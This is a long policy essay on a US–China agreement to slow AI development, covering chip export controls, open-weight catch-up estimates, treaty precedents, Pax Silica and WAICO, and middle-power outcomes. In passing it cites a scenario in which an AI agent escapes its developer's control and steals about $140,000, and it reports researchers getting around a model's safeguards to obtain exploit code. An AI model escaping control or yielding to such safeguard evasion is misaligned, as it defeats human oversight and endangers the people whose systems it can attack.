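
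### New chips and the machines that make them

Countries outside the agreement that wanted to keep advancing for years would need new chips, and only a few countries could supply them. Astral Codex Ten places all the important designers and factories in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes", and predicts that Washington and Beijing would simply tell them to supply only licensed customers. The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese authorities might not see themselves as client states, and an agreement would need their cooperation. The rule would bar anyone from selling advanced chips, or the machines for making them, to a buyer whose country does not accept the limits and inspections.

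The United States already has part of such a rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the November regulation, chip factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world need a licence to supply certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them. A new designer in a third country therefore can't order these chips from Taiwan without approval or a licence. Even designers in Israel, a close American partner, do not qualify as authorised and must seek approval.

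American law has much less power over chips that China designs and makes itself. Huawei still produces so few chips compared with Nvidia that its exports would hardly matter in a short pause. In a ten-year slowdown they could matter a great deal, and Beijing would have to apply the same rule to its own exporters. If both governments enforced it, outsiders would struggle to replace the lost supply. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country with no AI chips or supply chain might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. The main difficulty would be stopping sales before outsiders have stockpiled chips.

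### Published models

Outsiders could catch up much sooner by building on open-weight models. The best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. If closed developers stopped, open-weight developers continuing at their present pace would reach the frontier in about four months.

They would probably take longer, for the same reason that the follower in Gan's model does. If four-fifths of their progress comes from copying the leaders, the simplified formula from that model gives a *u* of 4 and a *δ* of 0.8/4, or 0.2 a month:

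*T* = ln(1 + 4) / 0.2 ≈ 8 months

The table shows how much the answer depends on copying. The last row covers the case where outsiders have only already published models and do their own research at a fifth of their former pace.

| Assumption | Months to reach the halted frontier |
|---|---|
| Present pace continues | 4 |
| 80% of progress comes from copying | 8 |
| 94% comes from copying | 12 |
| No further copying, own research at a fifth of the former pace | 20 |

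The wait may be longer in dangerous fields. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, a gap that grows to 12 to 14 months if 80% of progress comes from copying.

A ceiling that does not bind open-weight developers fails within about a year, even though they start behind. They would keep advancing after they reached it. At a fifth of their former pace, they would be five to six months of ordinary progress above the ceiling by the end of a three-year pause, and about 22 months above it after ten years. This estimate is cautious because it ignores new chips and the use of better models in research. Once open-weight models passed the ceiling, the US and China would be keeping limits that no longer held back the most capable AI in the world, and neither government would do that for long.

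At present the two governments could bind most of the important developers themselves. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement with Beijing would cover the companies that make them. If Chinese and American companies stopped publishing stronger models, outsiders would be in the position shown in the table's last row. The 20-month figure in that row depends on an invented research speed, but it is close to the couple of years given by Scher and colleagues.

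The agreement would have to limit publication as well as training. If a company legally trained a model at the ceiling and then published it, every outsider with enough chips would reach the ceiling as soon as it downloaded the model. Plan A advises against publishing the weights of frontier models for this reason. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes the scenario's warning that covert projects could use such models to start an intelligence explosion. On the scenario's default path, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open model, and terrorists might use one to design a biological weapon.

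Already published models would remain a problem. The MIRI draft caps their further training at 10^23 FLOP, which 750 H100s could perform in about four days. Outside inspected data centres, the cap would depend on the honesty of whoever had the chips, so the best protection against these models is still to know where the chips are.

### Companies and researchers that move

An AI company that could no longer train its next model in California or Hangzhou might try to move to another country. The American and Chinese governments can forbid a company to leave, but a foreign government decides whether to admit its staff. The Gulf states could offer energy and money, and Britain, France and Canada already have many AI researchers. A company would also want to take the weights of its unpublished models. The November regulation abolished the American export control on such weights, a Biden-era measure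 that the government had never enforced.

Development could move abroad even if no company did. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China build frontier AI together to reduce their dependence on the two leaders, much as European countries collaborated on particle physics at CERN and aircraft at Airbus. But if the leaders halted development, such a partnership would be trying to match systems that were no longer improving, and many researchers would be looking for work.

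A rule against this would have to apply to people and companies wherever they went. The United States did something similar in October 2022, when it required Americans to get a licence before helping to produce advanced chips in China. If Scher and colleagues are right that at most tens of thousands of people could do the forbidden research, governments could keep track of most of them. However, many researchers in American laboratories are foreign citizens, and the United States could not stop them from working in their own countries. Chip controls would again be more reliable, at least while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.

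### Three ways to bring other countries in

All of these rules depend on cooperation from governments that are not leading in AI development. The United States and China could offer those governments the same terms they accept themselves, create a separate class of members with fewer rights, or put countries that stay out at a disadvantage.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good example of equal membership. It bans chemical weapons for every member, and any member can request inspections of others, receive help if attacked with chemical weapons, and trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Members have these equal rights even though a council of 41 makes most decisions between the annual conferences. For AI, the same ceiling for all countries would be the easiest rule to defend in public. It would also favour countries that are behind, because they could keep advancing until they reached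 it. But thresholds may need to change every year as algorithms improve, and even a council of 41 might be too slow for that.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while the other members gave up the right to build any and accepted international inspections. In return, the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every state joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced that it was leaving. The five still have their arsenals, and many of the other members regard the promise of disarmament as broken.

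An AI version of the nuclear bargain would let American and Chinese companies train more capable models than anyone else, in exchange for giving other countries access to the results. Other countries would probably be less willing to accept this than they were to accept the nuclear bargain. Most states never wanted a nuclear bomb, and many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, whereas nearly every government wants advanced AI for its economy. Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to separate than in nuclear technology, where a reactor and a warhead are different objects. The same AI model may help one customer find a drug and another design a pathogen.

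The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, put pressure on countries outside it by barring members from trading in the controlled chemicals with them. A country that stayed out lost most of its suppliers and customers. Developing countries with low consumption received an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had held back until then, joined in 1991 and 1992. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the protocol.

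| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is limited | All members equally | All except five nuclear states | All, with more time for developing countries |
| What members received | Inspection rights, assistance, peaceful trade | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | Delay and money |
| Cost of staying out | Restrictions on trade in some chemicals | Restrictions on nuclear supplies | Ban on trade in the controlled chemicals |
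| AI equivalent | One ceiling and shared inspections | Model access for states under a lower limit | Chips only for members, with compensation |

Trade pressure might work better for AI than it did for the ozone layer, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than could make refrigerants. But industry found substitutes for the old refrigerants, while a country that gives up its own frontier model would have to rely on someone else's. The pressure also works only if the United States and China both apply it. If Washington cut off a state, that state could buy chips from Huawei, and Beijing would be tempted to allow the sales to win its friendship.

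China and India, two large countries with little interest in the limits, stayed outside until the richer members offered to pay. This suggests that threats alone might not be enough. For AI, money would probably have to come with dependable access to permitted models, since excluded countries would be losing that access.

### What the MIRI draft and Plan A would give other countries

The MIRI draft combines parts of all three approaches. It is fairer than the nuclear treaty because its limits also bind American and Chinese companies. However, voting power is unequal, since the United States and China begin as the only members of the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues would let states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" join, but they want few members so that the rules can change quickly.

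They expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, and would offer the rest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that still refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed if necessary by sanctions, visa bans and efforts to disrupt their AI projects. This seems realistic for small states but less convincing for the European Union, Japan or India, which could retaliate and whose cooperation the export controls would require.

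Plan A offers other countries more benefits but hardly more power. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules and get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future wealth from AI. Their companies could train models under the same ceiling and learn from research that American and Chinese companies would have to publish, so frontier developers might eventually appear in several countries. Canada and Mongolia, which would host the Chinese and American data centres, would also receive payments, jobs and a stake in the new AI economy. In return they would accept a military risk, because the rival power has to be able to reach the sites.

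Within a year or two of its start, the agreement would probably need to include other countries to survive. Forethought puts the two powers' combined share of the world's compute in the scenario at only 55% in 2040. The countries with the remaining 45% would have enough for a serious rival project if they could work together. Astral Codex Ten says including them "isn't strictly necessary" and is mainly a nice gesture, because no other country can do much with AI, but this underestimates them.

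Dennis and Manning's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines benefit sharing as attempts to help more countries gain from AI, and gain sooner. It identifies three usual motives: inclusive growth, technological self-determination in poorer countries, and geopolitical aims. Plan A's offers mainly serve geopolitical aims, so the form of the benefit matters. A model's owner can cut off access within minutes if the recipient breaks its promises. Money is harder to recover, but it doesn't help anyone train a forbidden model unless they spend it on chips.

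Data centres carry the greatest risk, because a host that seized one would have the main ingredient of frontier AI. Nuclear aid carried a similar risk. For its first nuclear test, in 1974, India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips that stop working without regular permission from abroad would reduce the danger, but a host might then doubt how much it had gained.

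### Pax Silica, the chip rule and China's AI organisation

While these plans have yet to be implemented, Washington and Beijing are gathering other countries into separate groups. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, refers to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". India became the tenth signatory in February 2026. By June the members included the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

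On 15 November the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor". It defines sensitive technologies partly by the military, intelligence or economic advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from them. The signatories stress working together to enforce their own rules against undue access to these technologies. They plan five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, secure hubs, and security. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials have discussed what the groups could deliver within six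 months.

Such a group could help enforce a common limit, because countries that already cooperate on export enforcement could use the same officials and records to track chips. But its membership does not match the supply chain. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign in San Francisco, and Taiwan is neither a signatory nor on The National's list of members.

The group's aims are a greater obstacle. The declaration doesn't mention limits on capability. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, presented it as part of a strategy to win the AI race, including by making American systems the world's default. When India joined, *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (News India Times, 2026) described the two governments' commitment to light regulation as an answer to "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes".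 Washington would have to ask partners it had recruited for a race to help it slow down. The request would be awkward, though they might agree because they depend on the United States for chips and security.

The chip rule came out at almost the same time as the declaration. The law firms date its release to 16 November, while *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) dates it to the 15th. It took effect on the 19th. Besides restricting rentals to Chinese companies, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned recipients that report monthly. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for deals between preapproved companies. Two of these countries had just promised to protect the supply chain with Washington, and were now suspected of leaking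 from it.

The most useful part of the rule for a future agreement is the requirement that suppliers keep records of who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. Inspectors checking a slowdown would want the same records. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use if an operator refuses to provide this information. Commerce has also said that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and trade blacklists, similar to the pressure the Montreal Protocol put on non-members.

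The rule could also make inspections harder to negotiate. The Commerce Department maintains that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A data centre in Malaysia that declared its past customers might therefore be admitting to years of violations, and the Malaysian government would want an amnesty before it allowed inspections. Chinese companies that lose rented computing power also have more reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips are harder for Washington to trace. Washington built the system to hold China back, so Beijing is unlikely to accept it as a neutral safety measure unless it also covers American companies.

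China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed an agreement to found in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, it contains no limits on training and no inspections. Xi described the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He also announced 5,000 places in training courses and seminars for developing countries and called for AI to remain under human control (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο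 οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026).

WAICO could bring in governments that would distrust an American invitation, especially Russia. It could also distribute benefits to developing countries, as the Montreal fund did, though 5,000 training places offer far less than access to frontier models. But if Beijing used it mainly to collect allies, its members might expect China to protect them from American limits. Beijing already criticises the other group on similar grounds. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign-ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be no "exclusive groupings" in AI, according to Tseng.

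Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so the two groups are not yet closed to each other. Three weeks after The National listed Kazakhstan as a member of Pax Silica, the country's president praised China's leadership in founding WAICO. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, each could present it to its own partners on the same terms, which would be faster than starting a new organisation with nearly 200 members. Both governments would first have to stop rewarding those partners for choosing a side.

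## What middle powers gain and lose under four outcomes

A middle power deciding whether to support a slowdown has to compare it with the alternatives, because a bad agreement could leave the country worse off than no agreement. Four outcomes cover most of the possibilities.

- In a closed deal, Washington and Beijing set the limits between themselves. Other countries must follow the limits if they want chips, but they have no vote and no guaranteed benefits.
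- In a wide agreement, dozens of countries vote on the limits, accept inspections and share access to models or the income from them.
- In a collapse, the two powers keep a deal for a few years and then resume the race.
- With no deal, the two governments go on talking and reporting incidents to each other while their companies compete.

The table compares these outcomes on five measures. Direct evidence exists only for the last column, so the entries in the other three are inferences from published scenarios and from estimates of how quickly followers catch up.

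| | Closed deal | Wide agreement | Collapse | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | At the two powers' discretion | Good, with a treaty behind it | Uncertain, and worst after the restart | Good, but Washington or Beijing can end it |
| Chance to catch up | Fair if the deal limits training, poor if it limits only releases | Good, up to the ceiling | Most gains disappear | Poor, though followers stay within months |
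| Military and cyber security | Less risk of disaster, weaker position against the two powers | Best | Worst | Rising danger, some access to defensive tools |
| Economic effect | Time to adapt, slower growth | Time to adapt and a share of income | Wasted investment, then sudden disruption | Fastest growth and fastest job losses |
| Voice in decisions | Very little, except for key suppliers | A vote | Little, and it ends with the deal | No seat, some bargaining power |

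### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

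The order came from the Commerce Department. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor.

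Washington restored American access first. On 26 June it allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

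The suspension shows that Washington can end foreign access to a frontier model within hours. It is weaker evidence that Washington would do so to punish a particular country, because the order covered all foreigners and the stated worry was misuse. The damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept working. If an older model could do nine-tenths of the work, a foreign company that relied on Fable 5 would lose about 0.5% of a year's benefit in 19 days. If its systems could not run at all without Fable 5, it would lose about 5%, plus any customers who left. The same order would do far more harm in a few years, once hospitals and power grids depended on frontier models.

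Controls on a model can also affect companies that don't think of themselves as its users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a business may have built the model into internal tools, or into agents that automatically send requests to the model. If a foreign employee or contractor uses those tools, the business may be exporting the model without a licence. The law firm expects the same problem with any future model that Washington considers a security threat.

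Some cases of pressure on individual countries are clearer. Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 because of British food safety standards (Winter-Levy and Leicht, *The AI Divide*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, draws a similar lesson from Ukraine, which lost some of its access to the Starlink satellite network while its army was relying on it in wartime (Gideon Rachman, *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, Búsqueda). In the English version of the column, *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Rachman argues that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen smaller countries' existing dependence.

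### Dependence in an unchecked race

Winter-Levy and Leicht wrote four months before the suspension that AI could reduce much of the world to "technological vassalage". They give three reasons. Middle powers cannot stockpile AI as they can weapons or fuel, because each request to a frontier model runs on a foreign company's servers. They will suffer from AI-assisted crime, better-armed enemies and job losses whether or not they have the best models. They also have little influence over how the technology develops. The leaders' advantage also reinforces itself, because computing power produces better models, which attract customers who pay for more computing power.

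The claim about stockpiling is too strong. A country with its own chips can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, and this year the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. But Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that models in a national data centre soon fall behind without updates, and that the chips eventually need replacing. A stored model could therefore keep a tax office running after a cut-off, but it would not keep the country near the frontier for long.

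Buyers also benefit from the race, because cheap Chinese models give them an alternative to American ones. While American and Chinese companies compete for foreign customers, a government that cuts off a country sends business to its rival's companies. This protection is weaker for countries that depend on Washington for their defence. According to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, the US government ordered its civilian agencies in October to stop using DeepSeek's products. Washington could press its allies to do the same.

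Winter-Levy and Leicht are more convincing about security. They note that a model behind the frontier may be good enough for attack but not for defence, particularly in hacking and biological weapons, in which case losing the best models would hurt defenders more than attackers. The June order fits this pattern, because it took Mythos 5 away from foreign organisations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

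Much of this argument would still hold after a closed deal, because the same two governments would control the same servers. Even under a wide agreement, most countries would buy their AI from a few foreign companies. Dependence is therefore a reason to want guaranteed access, and a slowdown would help with dependence only if its terms included that guarantee.

### Closed deals that limit releases or training

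*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes five possible futures. One, called "Diplomacy", includes a closed deal. In it, an AI agent escapes its developer's control in 2027 and steals about $140,000. Governments respond with summits and joint safety research, but development continues. In February 2029 another American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release, and asks Washington and Beijing to ban models above a certain level of ability.

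The two presidents agree to less than that. They forbid companies to release more capable models to the public, ban open models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP and promise better security at data centres. Neither president will stop companies from building stronger models for internal use, because each fears the other country would overtake their own.

For middle powers, these terms could be worse than no deal. They limit what the United States and China share with others but let both build what they like. In one of the scenario's two endings, about two and a half years pass before the first exception to the deal. If development continued at its former pace, American and Chinese companies would by then have models 30 months ahead of anything a foreign customer could use. Özcan and colleagues describe safety institutes outside the United States testing their ideas on old models because they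 cannot examine the systems they are supposed to make safe. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese militaries keep developing AI weapons.

If a deal capped training instead, the US and China would have no stronger models to withhold, and other countries could reach the cap in four to 20 months, based on the earlier estimates for open-weight developers. A middle power should therefore check whether a proposed deal limits training or only releases before considering how strict it is.

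Either kind of closed deal would benefit countries outside it by lowering the risk of a global AI catastrophe, which would harm even countries that had no part in building the AI. A ban on publishing the strongest models would also keep them away from terrorists everywhere. How much exclusion these benefits justify depends on how great the danger is. A government that thought a race carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a closed deal would halve it, would probably accept the deal, but one that put the risk at 0.1% would have little reason to.

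### García Herrero's N-2 group and The Tribune's duopoly

Political objections to a closed deal are about who makes the rules. Alicia García Herrero, an economist, writes in The Brussels Times that Europe is "firmly in the N-2 group", meaning all countries except the two AI powers. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing on 16 September, a week before Xi arrived in Washington, but this had no visible effect on the summit. The EU's AI Act already provides for the model evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds that Amodei wants, but neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use it. García Herrero fears a future in which the two powers handle their incidents privately and each lead their own club of countries, while Brussels regulates products made elsewhere.

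The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* makes a similar argument from India, warning that talks about strategic stability could turn into an attempt to set rules for everyone else. In September, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing, common standards and consideration of a UN body to verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign it.

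Both writers describe the situation without a deal. Europe and India already have no seat in rule-making, and a closed deal could make their exclusion harder to reverse. Washington and Beijing would have agreed in writing on what counts as a dangerous model and who may buy chips, and reopening those questions for a third country might upset a bargain that had been difficult to reach. The two powers could also keep control of the rules even as technology became more equal. Under a cap on training, European companies could eventually match American ones while the EU still had no say over the level of the cap.

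The Tribune also sees an advantage in the rivalry. Washington and Beijing may find it hard to collude if they compete for markets, and countries such as India can then bargain with both. Recent events give this some support. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* reports that within days of signing Washington's San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical AI cooperation with China.

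The scope of a closed deal would determine how much of this bargaining power survived. If both powers sold chips only to countries that accepted their limits, a country refused by the United States could no longer buy them from China instead. But if American and Chinese companies still competed for customers, as they would under Plan A, buyers could bargain over prices but not over rules.

The two powers might also need outsiders to check their deal. In "Multipolar World", an ending to another scenario by Özcan and colleagues, a nuclear standoff over Taiwan forces Washington and Beijing to pause some military AI projects. Neither trusts the other, so the EU and several neutral countries station auditors in data centres and chip factories. The two powers give the auditors more authority after each new dispute. By 2029 the EU argues that it cannot monitor technology it does not understand,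 and wins permission to develop advanced AI under joint American and Chinese supervision.

Middle powers gain influence in this scenario, but the economy suffers. The auditors can't reliably tell ordinary use of a model from secret training, so governments restrict commercial AI and markets crash. The US and China also might not want third-country auditors. The MIRI draft and Plan A both rely mainly on American and Chinese inspectors, who have a stronger motive to find each other's violations.

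### Time to adapt and the chance to catch up

Supporters of a slowdown can argue that it would help middle powers by giving them time to adapt and letting them narrow the gap. Özcan and colleagues illustrate the first benefit in an ending called "A Bright Winter", in which AI progress stalls in the late 2020s because developers run short of good data and money. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, large companies and essential services build stronger cyber defences, and cheap open models spread. This slowdown has technical and financial causes, so the ending illustrates what slower progress might do but little about how an agreement would work.

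A middle power would gain time to prepare under either a closed deal or a wide one, as long as the AI available to its employers and its enemies improved more slowly. A deal that limited only releases would slow improvement in the AI available to employers, but would give no protection against American or Chinese military systems. A government that expected the slowdown to last might also waste the time by putting off retraining workers and repairing old computer systems, both of which take years.

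Whether a slowdown would help middle powers catch up depends on what would happen without one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the view that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, and estimates of computing power support this. But an unchecked race wouldn't necessarily widen the gap in months, because developers who copy the leaders move faster when the leaders do. Even if the lag stayed at four months, it could become more dangerous, because AI may advance much further in four months once it does most of the research.

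A slowdown could let countries close that gap up to the agreed ceiling, but only if they have enough chips and researchers. A country that had never tried to train its own models would gain little from the right to train them. For most middle powers, reliable access to other people's models is probably worth more than the chance to build equivalent ones.

### What a wide agreement would share

The other ending of the Diplomacy scenario, "Licensed Utopia", describes a wide agreement in fair detail. After researchers find a way to detect deception in AI systems, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in 2031. Companies may develop models up to a capability threshold, which member countries review every year and can raise by a supermajority vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the companies. Licensed companies pay a fee and a 25% tax, and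 member countries share the revenue according to their population and development needs.

As a simplified example, if the tax applied to $1 trillion of income and 6 billion people lived in member countries, equal shares would come to about $42 a person. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would receive $60 billion a year, the Netherlands about $750 million, and the United Arab Emirates less than $500 million. Adjusting for development needs would move even more money to poorer countries. A formula like this might win over India, but the Dutch and Emirati governments would need other reasons to join.

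Middle powers would still be dependent under the treaty. In the scenario, only a few companies get licences, and many people worry about how much power those companies have. The EU proposes keeping the models in secure public facilities and letting businesses use them only through a controlled connection, but the companies and some other governments resist. A country outside the treaty tries to steal a model, and two researchers give away important methods after being blackmailed. These details are invented, but similar conflicts are likely under any agreement in which a few companies hold something every country wants.

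Access would be more secure than it is now if the treaty said when a government could suspend access. An order like the one in June would need a published reason and a time limit, and the countries affected could challenge it. Washington would still be physically able to switch off a model, but breaking a treaty with dozens of partners would have worse consequences for it than sending a letter to one company.

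A wide agreement is better for middle powers than the other outcomes on almost every measure, but it is probably the least likely. In the scenario, it comes two years after the closed deal, and only after a scientific breakthrough that makes powerful AI easier to control. A middle power that opposes every closed deal might therefore be opposing the first step towards the agreement it wants. But if it accepts a closed deal, the wide agreement may never follow.

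### When a deal fails after a few years

"Unstable Pause", the ending without the breakthrough, describes how this might happen. The 2029 ban on releases holds until July 2031. By then an American company has AI systems that can do original scientific research, and its chief executive tells the president that the country needs them to stay ahead of China. The president approves a 12-month trial of the systems on government projects, using computers cut off from outside networks, and Beijing starts its own trial within days. Both governments call the trials confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a race. The pause formally continues, so other countries get neither the new systems nor effective limits.

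If the deal had limited training, a middle power might have caught up before it collapsed. It would probably not stay level for long. Take a country with a fifth of the compute that lies outside the United States and China, which is about a twentieth of the American total. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the country's own research would move at √(1/20), or about 22%, of the American speed. Without copying, it would be more than nine months behind a year after the restart. If it also closed 10.6% of the gap every month by copying, as the follower does in Gan's main example, the gap after 12 months would be

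(0.78 / 0.106) × (1 − e^(−0.106 × 12)) ≈ 5.3 months.

The lag would then be roughly as long as it is for open-weight developers today. Copying might also become harder, because governments that had just left an agreement would probably guard their models closely.

Security would be worst just after the restart. The US and China would have more chips than before the deal and strong reasons to work in secret, while other countries might have reduced their own AI programmes to comply. A middle power that had helped enforce the limits could also face retaliation from the side it had accused.

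Some gains from the pause would survive a collapse, though. A hospital that had replaced vulnerable software would remain safer, workers would keep their new skills, and alignment research would not be lost. A collapse would therefore be worse than no deal only if the restart were more dangerous than the race it interrupted, or if countries had given up capabilities they could not quickly rebuild. An agreement that lets chips pile up makes a more dangerous restart more likely, and one that requires outsiders to surrender chips causes that loss of capabilities.

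### A chip-equipment supplier, the Netherlands

The Netherlands has the strongest position of the three countries considered here because ASML has no substitute. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that the United States could not quickly build its own extreme-ultraviolet machines, and that every advanced chip factory needs continuing access to ASML's equipment and expertise. The Netherlands therefore keeps its leverage after a machine is sold. It could demand a say even in a closed deal if the deal tried to control the supply of new chips.

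The economic effect on ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, depends on the type of limit. A restriction on chip production would reduce its sales, possibly for decades. Plan A would let compute keep growing and would probably be much better for the company. A race would also bring high demand, but with more political pressure. In the Arms Race scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the US, without warning the EU, stops European companies from selling chipmaking tools and even spare parts to China. When the EU protests, the US threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe. China can apply pressure as well, because it is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard.

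A collapse would be difficult for ASML even if orders surged afterwards. Its suppliers might have closed or moved into other work during the years of low demand, and it could not replace them in a few months. The Dutch government would therefore have more reason than most governments to prefer limits that change gradually.

### A Gulf host, the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates depends on foreign chips, and the November US rule generally requires a licence for advanced ones. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add further export controls. The Emirates has signed Washington's San Francisco Declaration and the September call for control of frontier models, so its government seems to want both good relations with Washington and some international oversight.

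With no deal, the Emirates can earn money from the race for as long as the licences continue. A closed deal could help or ruin this business. If it limited only training, data centres in the Gulf could keep serving customers under inspection. In the Diplomacy scenario, American and Chinese companies may at first run their next generation of models only in their most secure data centres. A foreign host would probably lose that work and keep only the older models, which earn less. Plan A poses a different problem for the Emirates because it would put the two powers' main data centres in Canada and Mongolia.

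Unused chips lose value quickly. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion. If they stayed useful for five years, a year without customers would waste about $600 million, not counting the building and power lines. If the slowdown collapsed, the same chips might become very valuable, but the host could have trouble controlling who used them. Washington could threaten to stop supplying parts, and the United States and China might each regard a large data centre serving the other as a military target.

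A wide agreement would give the UAE little tax revenue, because its population is small and rich. It might get a guaranteed supply of chips in return for permanent inspections. That guarantee could be worth more to a host country than a share of the tax, because investors could plan beyond the next American export licence.

### A large market, India

India's influence comes from the number of people and companies that might buy AI. It cannot stop the production of advanced chips, and neither the US nor China depends on its data centres yet. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that India's large stores of data from professional services could be useful for training. But once a company has copied the data, it no longer needs India's permission to use it, so this advantage could disappear after one sale.

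Without a deal, India can make American and Chinese suppliers compete, although its distrust of Beijing limits how much it would rely on Chinese ones. Its companies are already committing to American models. For example, Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, will provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, according to Anthropic. Another order like the one in June could stop much of that work at once. India earns a great deal from programming and office services for foreign clients, which are among the first kinds of work that AI can do, so fast AI progress could hurt it even with excellent access to models.

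India would therefore benefit more than the Netherlands from the time a slowdown would give it to prepare its workforce. But according to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between leading countries and the rest. A closed deal that limited only releases would freeze that gap. A closed deal that capped training would let Indian companies approach the frontier if they could get the chips, though India would have no vote on the cap.

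India would benefit most from a wide agreement, because its population would bring it a large share of any common revenue and other members would want its market inside the system. A collapse could be especially harmful if the government had treated the pause as permanent. Millions of young people might have trained for office jobs that lasted through the slowdown but disappeared within a few years of its end.

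## What a middle power can do before and during negotiations

A middle power can start preparing for these outcomes before Washington and Beijing agree on anything. It can seek a seat at the talks, offer help with inspections, use its place in the supply chain, secure access to models, build some of its own, keep ties to both powers and adapt its economy. Most governments will combine several of these, but some combinations work badly. A country that threatens to withhold chip machines, for example, will struggle to present itself as a neutral inspector.

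### What governments have enacted so far

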